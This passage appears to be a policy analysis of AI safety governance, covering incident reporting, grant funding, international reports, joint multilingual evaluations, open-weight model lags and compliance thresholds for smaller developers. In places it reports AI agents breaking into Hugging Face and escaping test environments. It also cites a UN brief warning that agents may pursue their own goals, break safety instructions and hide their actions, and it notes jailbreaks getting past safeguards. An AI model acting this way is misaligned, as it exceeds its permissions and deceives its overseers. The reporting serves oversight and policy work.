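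India's AI guidelines propose a national database where AI incidents can be reported without the threat of a penalty. An Indian committee on AI in finance also recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage companies to disclose problems quickly. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately left out penalties.

The American cases make the concern more pressing because OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their agents' break-ins, which investigators can now use against them. Developers who see this may write less down. There is no direct evidence yet that any have, and customers or victims would have discovered some of the incidents anyway.

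A company can also comply in form only. Most of the evaluation rules in the study name a type of test but set no standard for passing it, so a company can satisfy them by running an easy test and writing a long report. The AI Office can partly address this by using its power to evaluate models itself, if it has enough skilled staff.

Relying on consent is most likely to fail for the models that most need testing. A highly capable model gives a company more commercial secrets to protect and gives its government more reason to keep the model in the country. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models. This is only one episode, and it was caused by a government, not a company trying to hide bad results. Consent had worked well for almost three years before that. But that record is weak evidence of what a company would do if it expected a test to go badly and delay a valuable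 release.

Companies' candour under voluntary arrangements is also limited. Evaluators generally report that access is inconsistent and that companies give them days rather than weeks, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. A regulator with legal powers might receive more guarded answers, but it could at least require companies to answer.

Legal duties and voluntary cooperation suit different kinds of information. A law can define access to a model or a deadline for reporting an incident, which are also what a public body most needs to keep. It is much harder to write a law that makes engineers explain frankly why a safeguard failed. Binding duties therefore make most sense as a minimum, with voluntary cooperation on top. The AI Office seems to want this combination, since an official told Tech Policy Press that it would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers while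 using its new powers.

The law can also reduce the conflict between the two by punishing concealment more heavily than honestly reported failure. That would be especially useful for near misses, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment but is stopped before it harms anyone. A company can easily keep these cases quiet, and none of the twenty jurisdictions requires companies to report them.

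## What does research shared among governments, universities, charities and companies add?

Shared research can compare how different testers score the same model, check safeguards in languages that few developers' staff speak, and produce rules that rival companies accept. It has been less successful at keeping up with new models and giving poorer countries an equal say. The main examples are a grant fund, two international reviews of the evidence, a series of joint tests and a European code of practice.

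### A shared grant fund: the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on alignment, which attracts too little private money because everyone benefits from the results. UK AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. The 16 funders also include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, British research agencies and charities such as Schmidt Sciences.

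The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out how the funders would choose among them:

1. Applicants submitted a short outline. AISI assessed whether it was relevant, feasible, original and useful, and whether the team could deliver it.
2. Shortlisted applicants, of whom there were 101, worked with an assigned "research sponsor" for four weeks to improve their plans and budgets.
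3. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals.
4. Each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria before the final decisions.

Sixty projects, about one in 13 of those that applied, won grants averaging about £450,000. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives shape an AI system's behaviour, including what it should remember or deliberately forget. A Stanford team is working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language.

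Shared research has added more by widening the range of people involved than by pooling money. The money is useful, but one government could have supplied it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that ARIA, one of the British agencies in the coalition, had already put £59 million into its own safety programme. The grantees work in eight countries, and a member government can fund its own researchers within the common scheme. Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, reports that Canada's safety institute is funding four Canadian researchers this way. Grantees can also get more computing power than most universities have.

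It is too early to judge the research, because UK AISI announced the grants less than ten months before December 2026. In February AISI said applications would reopen in the summer for a second round, but it now writes on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Can companies fund research on their own risks?

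OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are helping to pay for research that could show that their own products are dangerous. This conflict of interest is more serious because each funder is allowed to use its own criteria. A company could give a low score to a project that might embarrass it or help a competitor, and the guidance does not require funders to publish their scores. The advisory board also has industry links. Its members include a scientist at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, who was on OpenAI's board when the project began.

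But no single company controls the fund, and an independent panel assesses every full proposal. It is also fair for companies to pay for research that benefits them. Without OpenAI's contribution, the fund could have supported about 12 fewer average-sized projects. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, also argues for funding outsiders because the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions.

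Companies may have more influence over which subjects get funded than over any particular finding. The Alignment Project funds ways to prevent harm from misaligned systems, a problem that developers also want to solve. It was not set up to study whether people become addicted to chatbots, one of the subjects that Strauss and colleagues found companies neglecting, so more money for alignment will not fill that gap.

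Companies could reduce the conflict by continuing to pay but leaving the scoring to the panel. Some might give less if they had less influence, but the public would have more reason to trust the choice of projects.

Researchers can have conflicts of interest too. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded LawZero, one of its grantees. The application guidance gives the board no role in choosing projects, but the field is so small that the same people often advise funders, apply for grants and review the evidence.

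### Should AISI fund research at all?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should not become a research funder, because doing so might overstretch its technical staff, its most important asset. They would rather it helped set research priorities and lent its experts to large projects run with ARIA.

AISI already funds research through the Alignment Project, its seed grants for protecting societal systems, and a Challenge Fund for work on AI security and misuse, according to UK AISI's *Grants* page. But the concern about staff time is reasonable. There were 101 shortlisted proposals, roughly one for each member of AISI's technical staff, and AISI also offers the winners expert support throughout their projects.

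Those staff are useful to a grant programme because they test frontier models and know which problems are unsolved, but they don't need to handle contracts and monthly payments. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, is already part of the coalition and could do the administration while AISI chose the questions and helped judge the answers.

### The International AI Safety Report

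Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the report after the Bletchley Park summit, and more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. After specialists had reviewed early drafts, the writers sent a full draft to three groups:

- an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations;
- senior researchers from universities and elsewhere;
- companies and civil society groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

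None of these reviewers has a veto. The writers use the comments they find appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. The countries' panel gives only technical feedback.

A company could not have credibly produced this assessment, because it would have been judging its own products and its competitors'. A report by one government could have looked like a statement of that government's policy. Britain still has a large role, since AISI provides much of the secretariat. Bengio and colleagues list China, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries that nominated panel members, but not the United States.

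Reports that need wide agreement can end up containing only what nobody disputes. The rules in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice are meant to prevent this. Contributors should seek consensus, but the text should explain where experts disagree and can include dissenting views. The report makes no policy recommendations, which avoids one kind of dispute but also makes its effect on policy hard to trace. However, India's technology minister wrote a foreword, and the British government planned to present the report at India's AI summit.

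Delay is a harder problem. The February 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In July, the UN's scientific panel estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, that complexity would grow between three- and eightfold between annual editions. The report is still useful for understanding how a risk arises, but readers will need other sources for the latest measurements.

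### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more subjects than the *International AI Safety Report*, including education, the economy and human rights. Its 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The UN's *AI explained* describes their role as scientific, not regulatory. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

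The Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a dispute over how independent the panel should be. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some way to guide the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Independence protects the science from pressure, but it also gives governments with few AI experts of their own less influence over what the panel studies.

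Agreement was broader on keeping out the influence of big technology companies. Even so, four of the 40 experts work mainly for such companies in the US. Excluding them would have removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also have left out people who may know how companies build and test their models.

The panel works much faster than the UN's climate panel, whose reports take six to seven years. It publishes a report every year and shorter briefs in between. The first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after the event. The experts found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more worried that current training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they had done. Because the briefs are produced quickly, they get less scientific scrutiny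 than the annual reports.

The brief also counters the complaint that consensus produces weak findings. The accompanying press release, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Earlier, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had criticised the definition of AI agreed by the 40 experts because it leaves out the people who design and train the models. This omission could make companies seem less responsible for what their systems do, though the later brief at least named the company involved.

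Governments used the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* as the scientific starting point for the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel's next annual report is due in time for a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Giving diplomats the same evidence is useful, particularly for countries without a testing institute, but it doesn't commit any country to act on it.

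### Joint tests of models

Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. They have published three joint tests, each intended mainly to improve testing methods.

| Joint test | What the members tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open-weight model on maths, reading and multilingual questions | US, UK and Singapore |
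| February 2025 | Two open-weight models' safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with smaller repeat tests by Australia and Japan |
| July 2025 | Agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages, plus hacking tasks | Singapore and the UK, with further tests by Australia, France, South Korea and the EU |

The first test showed that a model's score can depend heavily on who tests it. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the same model scored 73.3 out of 100 when the British institute tested it, 77.5 with Singapore's institute and 82.7 with the American one. The American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions. On school maths problems, Singapore first reported 89.9%, several points below the others. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to differences in how the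 testers extracted answers and limited their length. After the institutes fixed their code together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American result.

A single institute would probably not have noticed either effect. A government comparing two published scores could easily mistake a difference between testers for a difference between models.

For the second test, members prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts and native speakers judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. However, the models protected privacy better in some other languages than in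 English.

The institutes also compared an AI judge with the human reviewers. The judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, an Indian language. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a named person's lock of hair and asked whether they could run a DNA test on it. The model explained what would make the test work and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the caution, while the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

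Agents were even harder to judge. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that two AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and language. The AI judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and were usually too lenient. A country that relied only on automated scoring would tend to overestimate how safe an agent was.

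One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on fraud and private data, and the other passed 23%. These figures understate how often the agents behaved safely, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or misusing its tools. Results did not differ consistently between languages. With only 156 tasks for each model in each language, a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

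### Who designs the tests and who runs them?

Joint tests can use poorer countries' knowledge without giving them much control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in three joint testing exercises. Kenya, the only African member, reviewed Swahili answers in the second. In the third, it also wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own methods, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

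Canada has no documented model runs either, so poverty does not fully explain why Kenya has none. It is unclear from the records whether either country wanted a different role. Kenya's role grew between the exercises, and its tasks added locally important risks to an international test. But designing a task is less useful to a country if someone else decides whether it can repeat the task on the next model.

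Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. African researchers were highly independent in only two, where they controlled the design and the resources. One of these projects used about 20 hours of grant-funded processing time on advanced chips, so independence did not always require a large computing budget. The paper recommends that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least part of the work and be free to publish. It also recommends funding that lasts longer than one project.

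The network has used some of what it learned to write guidance for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments and to record each change they make to their instructions. It does not cover agents in depth, although agents caused that summer's most serious incidents. Network members plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025, so this work is falling behind the technology.

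### The EU code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies technical detail that the EU's AI Act leaves out of its rules for developers. Independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The experts published three drafts for comment before the Commission released the final code on 10 July 2025.

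As NAAIMES notes, the code requires evaluations to meet three scientific standards. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. External validity means that the result also applies outside the test. Reproducibility means that another tester can get the same result, a standard that Singapore's first maths score would have failed.

The code also goes further than the Act by calling for independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is realistic because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could become an easy excuse for avoiding outside evaluation.

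Critics objected that companies were helping to write their own rules. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers of leading models got special workshops, while civil society had less access. Companies did have more opportunities to argue their case, but the experts wrote the text and the companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

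OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, so it is clearer who uses it than who uses the reports or joint tests. One company could have written similar rules for itself, but its rivals would have had little reason to adopt them. But negotiating with so many people took time. The code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out more than two months late, which left developers about three weeks to prepare before their duties under the Act began.

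## Should commitments cover smaller developers, and can startups bear them?

Some safety commitments should cover any developer whose model could do serious harm, however small the company, because smaller developers now match the leading companies' models within months. Few startups train such models, and those that can pay for the training can also afford basic tests and reports. Small firms that build AI products for sensitive uses such as medicine or recruitment find compliance harder to afford, but California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not apply to them.

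### How far behind are open-weight models?

A leading company's safeguards provide only temporary protection if a less careful developer can soon release a similar model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that protection lasts by giving two open-weight models the same hacking tests as older closed models. It defined the lag as the time between the release of a closed frontier model and the release of the open-weight model that roughly matched it.

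In the first kind of test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest needed at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

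The second kind used cyber ranges such as The Last Ones, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI averaged the number of steps each model completed over ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used only a few ranges. A model may also stall because it can't follow a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI did not tune its methods to the open-weight models, so those models may be slightly better than they looked.

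The estimate of four to seven months has held up fairly well. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had reached the level of a closed model from June. Moonshot had released the model in October and its weights in November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index from the research group Epoch AI and found a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

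The lag in general ability may be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, however, the joint American and British tests of the earlier Kimi K3 fit a pattern since 2025 of Chinese models trailing American ones at hacking. NIST described the tests as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks.

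A delay of a few months before a capability spreads can still be useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build a complete cyberattack by itself. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

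Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so that comparison warrants some caution. But the American testing center also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it received.

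### Which safeguards survive a download?

Filters, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Safeguards inside the model last longer, but anyone with the weights can try to train them away.

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | They work only where the operator chooses to run them |
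| Monitoring, bans and withdrawal of the model | The developer loses all three for private copies |
| Training the model to refuse | Further training can often undo it easily |
| Keeping hazardous material out of the training data | It is harder to undo, but further training sometimes does |
| Testing before release | It still works, because it comes first |
| Early access for defenders | It still works, for the same reason |

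The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its safety work before release. A promise to test the model with its refusals removed can be very useful, because a capable attacker will use that version, whereas a promise to watch for misuse after release is of little use. If the tests go badly, the developer can hold back the weights and offer the model only through its own servers. These commitments make as much sense for small developers as for large ones.

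### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had investigated for seven months with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

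IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers. Both run the models themselves, and Airbnb's are on servers in the US, which greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

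AISI's costs help explain the appeal. A long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The committees compare the trend to the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. The companies' own figures show that they depend on these models, though three companies are a small sample and both committees have a political interest in the threat from China.

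The developers that follow the leaders most closely are mostly Chinese, which complicates the case for wider coverage. An American law that covered every startup in California would do little about GLM-5.3, and it could push American deployers further towards Chinese models if it made American open-weight models slower or more expensive to release.

The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract them through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. To the extent that this is true, the lag depends partly on the leading companies' security. A company that detects mass copying of its model's answers would slow its followers as well as protect its business.

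### What smaller developers contribute

Open-weight models have benefits that closed ones cannot easily match. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw the model. Open weights also support outside research, including some of AISI's own. If only large companies could afford to release models, this research would depend more on their cooperation.

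In summer 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights. In it, they asked policymakers to address genuine risks through targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). Some signers also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run both open and closed models.

Slater also points out that many proposals assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. A small developer that publishes weights cannot obey a rule based on that assumption, however much it spends. In California, open-source developers noticed such mismatches in recent bills and got lawmakers to fix them without giving up the safety goals. But this took legal and technical expertise that many small developers lack.

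In the Cato Institute article *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, Huddleston (2026) argues that policies blocking competitive American open-source models would harm the country's AI industry. This is a good argument against banning open weights or making them impractical, but a much weaker one against testing a highly capable model before release, because the developer can still publish the model if it passes.

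Some people who follow open models closely are also becoming more worried. After a wave of serious software vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise. Lambert also saw the strain on cyber first responders as a sign that the system was working.

### How much does compliance cost a small firm?

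Some compliance costs are fixed. A small company has to read the law, write the documents and find a tester just as a large one does, but it has less revenue to pay for this work.

The best-known cost estimates, from 2021, concern the EU's rules for high-risk AI products, such as some medical and recruitment software. The European Commission paid for a study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The study estimated that a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for checking a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent think tank receives money from technology companies, then argued that one high-risk product could cost a small firm up to €400,000. CEPS researchers objected that many firms already had such a system and would not have to pay for a new one.

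Suppose that a firm does have to pay the full €400,000:

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €10 million | €10 billion |
| Compliance cost | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Share of revenue | 4% | 0.004% |

A €400,000 bill would take 4% of revenue from a small firm with €10 million in sales, but 0.004% from a large firm with €10 billion, making the small firm's burden 1,000 times as heavy. In practice the large firm would have more products and pay more, but even a bill 50 times higher, at €20 million, would be only 0.2% of its revenue. A 4% cost could wipe out a small firm's profit, so critics of the EU's product rules have a point about the burden on small firms.

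By contrast, a startup that trains a frontier model can afford safety work even if its revenue is tiny, because its investors are already funding development that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Compliance at €400,000 would add 0.2% to a €200 million project, and even a bill ten times as high would add only 2%.

Waiting for an outside tester can cost a startup more than the paperwork. If the startup spends €1 million a month on staff and computing, a two-month wait costs it €2 million, five times the compliance bill in the example. Qualified testers are scarce and likely to serve large companies first. A fixed deadline for finishing tests would therefore help startups more than shorter forms.

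Different rules in different places also add to the cost. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a national standard, so that companies would not face "50 discordant State ones" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). States can reduce this problem by copying each other's laws, as New York has largely done with California's.

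### Do large companies write rules that suit them?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A leading AI company might support expensive audits because startups cannot afford them.

New York's RAISE Act is a useful test of this theory because lawmakers changed it substantially. The June 2025 version banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final law has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments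 also define large developers by revenue instead of computing.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. It quotes a memorandum in which she justified them by saying that the bill would have imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

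The largest companies gained from the lower penalties and the removal of the ban, and startups gained from the revenue test. This fits better with the theory that big companies use their influence to get weaker rules for everybody than with the theory that they use regulation to keep small companies out. However, the changes alone do not prove that lobbying caused them.

Technical standards may be a more likely route to capture. California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If the standards body that three leading companies are exploring defines those practices, customers and insurers may expect startups to follow them even where the law does not require it. Giving small developers and public bodies real votes on such standards would reduce this risk.

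### Four ways to draw the line

A law can cover developers based on how much computing they used, how much money they make, what their models can do, or how many people use those models.

**Training computation.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. A common rule of thumb is:

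training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet it was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. As training methods improve, dangerous models may increasingly fall below a fixed threshold. Distillation makes this worse, because the smaller model benefits from computing that somebody else did.

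**Revenue.** Both states put heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a rich company cannot avoid these duties by moving its AI work to a subsidiary. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold protects startups from costs they cannot meet, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was about 312 million yuan, or roughly $43 million, far below the threshold. A startup can also raise billions of dollars before it sells anything.

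A threshold based on **measured capability** comes closest to tracking what matters, and the federal Executive Order 14409 uses one for hacking ability. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has built and tested it. The result also depends on the tester's skill and computing budget, so a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could run a weak test.

A law can set its scope by use, covering models with many users or products in sensitive areas such as medicine. This is sensible for everyday errors, which do more damage when more people rely on a model. It is less suited to misuse, since one skilled attacker may be enough to cause harm. Use of open-weight models is also hard to measure, and the House committees found that much of the US use of Chinese models is difficult to track.

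SB 53 combines computing with revenue. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives every frontier developer some basic duties:

- It must publish a short report when it releases a model, with facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
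- It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish staff who report certain dangers.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The RAISE Act has nearly the same duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, exempts universities' academic research and makes large developers, not startups, pay for running the scheme.

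Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's law, under which developers give similar information to regulators. The EU has no revenue exemption for models with systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold should not be classified that way.

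| Developer | California and New York | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Large company with a model above 10²⁶ | All duties | Covered |
| Startup with a model above 10²⁶ and revenue below $500 million | Basic duties | Covered |
| Developer with a model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Not covered | Presumed covered |
| Developer with a model below 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates it |
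| Startup that lightly adapts another company's model | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |

Schwab and colleagues use published estimates to place Mistral and Cohere, the best-known French and Canadian developers, below 10²⁶, so neither state's law would apply to them. The last row covers a large share of AI startups. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the duties of a model developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

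California and New York place duties on a middle tier of smaller frontier developers, but both laws allow the attorney general to seek civil penalties only from large ones. A startup that trained a frontier model and failed to report a deadly incident would break the law but face no fine under those provisions. Companies that joined the 2023 White House pledge late tended to score lower than early signers, so smaller developers may not comply without enforcement. A modest fine for failing to report an incident would close this gap without adding paperwork.

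California's lawmakers acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

A better approach would require every developer above a fairly low computing threshold to run a standard set of tests, and would impose heavier duties only on those whose models did well at dangerous tasks. Revenue would determine who pays for the tests, but low revenue would not exempt a developer whose model is dangerous.

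### What help would startups need?

Standard tests need not be expensive to run. AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, use at most 875 million tokens. At the price of AISI's long Claude Opus runs, about 85 cents per million tokens, they would cost less than $750. Harder tests cost more, but 12 runs on Zero Energy at the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra would cost only about $2,000.

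The expensive part of testing is the expert work of designing the tests, building the simulated networks and interpreting the results. A public institute can do much of this once for everybody. AISI's free Inspect software already saves startups from writing their own testing system, though it does not provide cybersecurity expertise. Access to ready-made tests and a few days of specialist help would probably help a small developer more than a cash grant of the same value. The institute would have to keep some tasks secret, or developers could train their models to do well on them.

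SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for research and innovation. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it, and the law does not provide the money to build the cluster. Cheaper computing would help universities and startups train and study models, but they would still have to pay for lawyers and testers. Public computing could also help someone build a dangerous model, so operators should make safety testing a condition of large allocations.

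A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop or try out a product under a regulator's supervision, with advice on how to comply. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes and gives small firms priority and generally free access. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, though it can still be liable for harm to other people.

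Some evidence from finance suggests that sandboxes help. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox run by Britain's financial regulator. However, investors may have seen a place in the sandbox as a sign of quality, and that advantage would shrink if every startup had one. Supervisors also have time for only a limited number of firms.

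Sandboxes work best for products that a company can change or withdraw, such as software that helps a doctor read scans. They are less useful for a highly capable open-weight model, because the trial ends when the developer publishes the weights. A startup planning such a release needs testing beforehand and a regulator that can quickly tell it whether the results are good enough.

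## Do safety rules weaken a country's position in AI?

Safety rules can weaken a country's position in AI, but the rules now in force seem to matter much less than chips, capital and market size. The argument against safety rules also varies by place. The US worries about losing its lead over China, Britain about losing access to American models, and the EU about its companies falling further behind.

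### The American argument: China would catch up

President Trump made the case in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but named no rules, and said winning would help deal with the risks. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US would not let anyone "control and stifle" AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because a president who opposes only international rules could still accept strict American ones.

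The full argument is that a lead in AI brings military and economic power, that American rules slow only American developers, and that a world led by Chinese AI would be more dangerous than one in which American companies take some risks. How convincing this is depends partly on the size of the American lead and how much a rule would reduce it.

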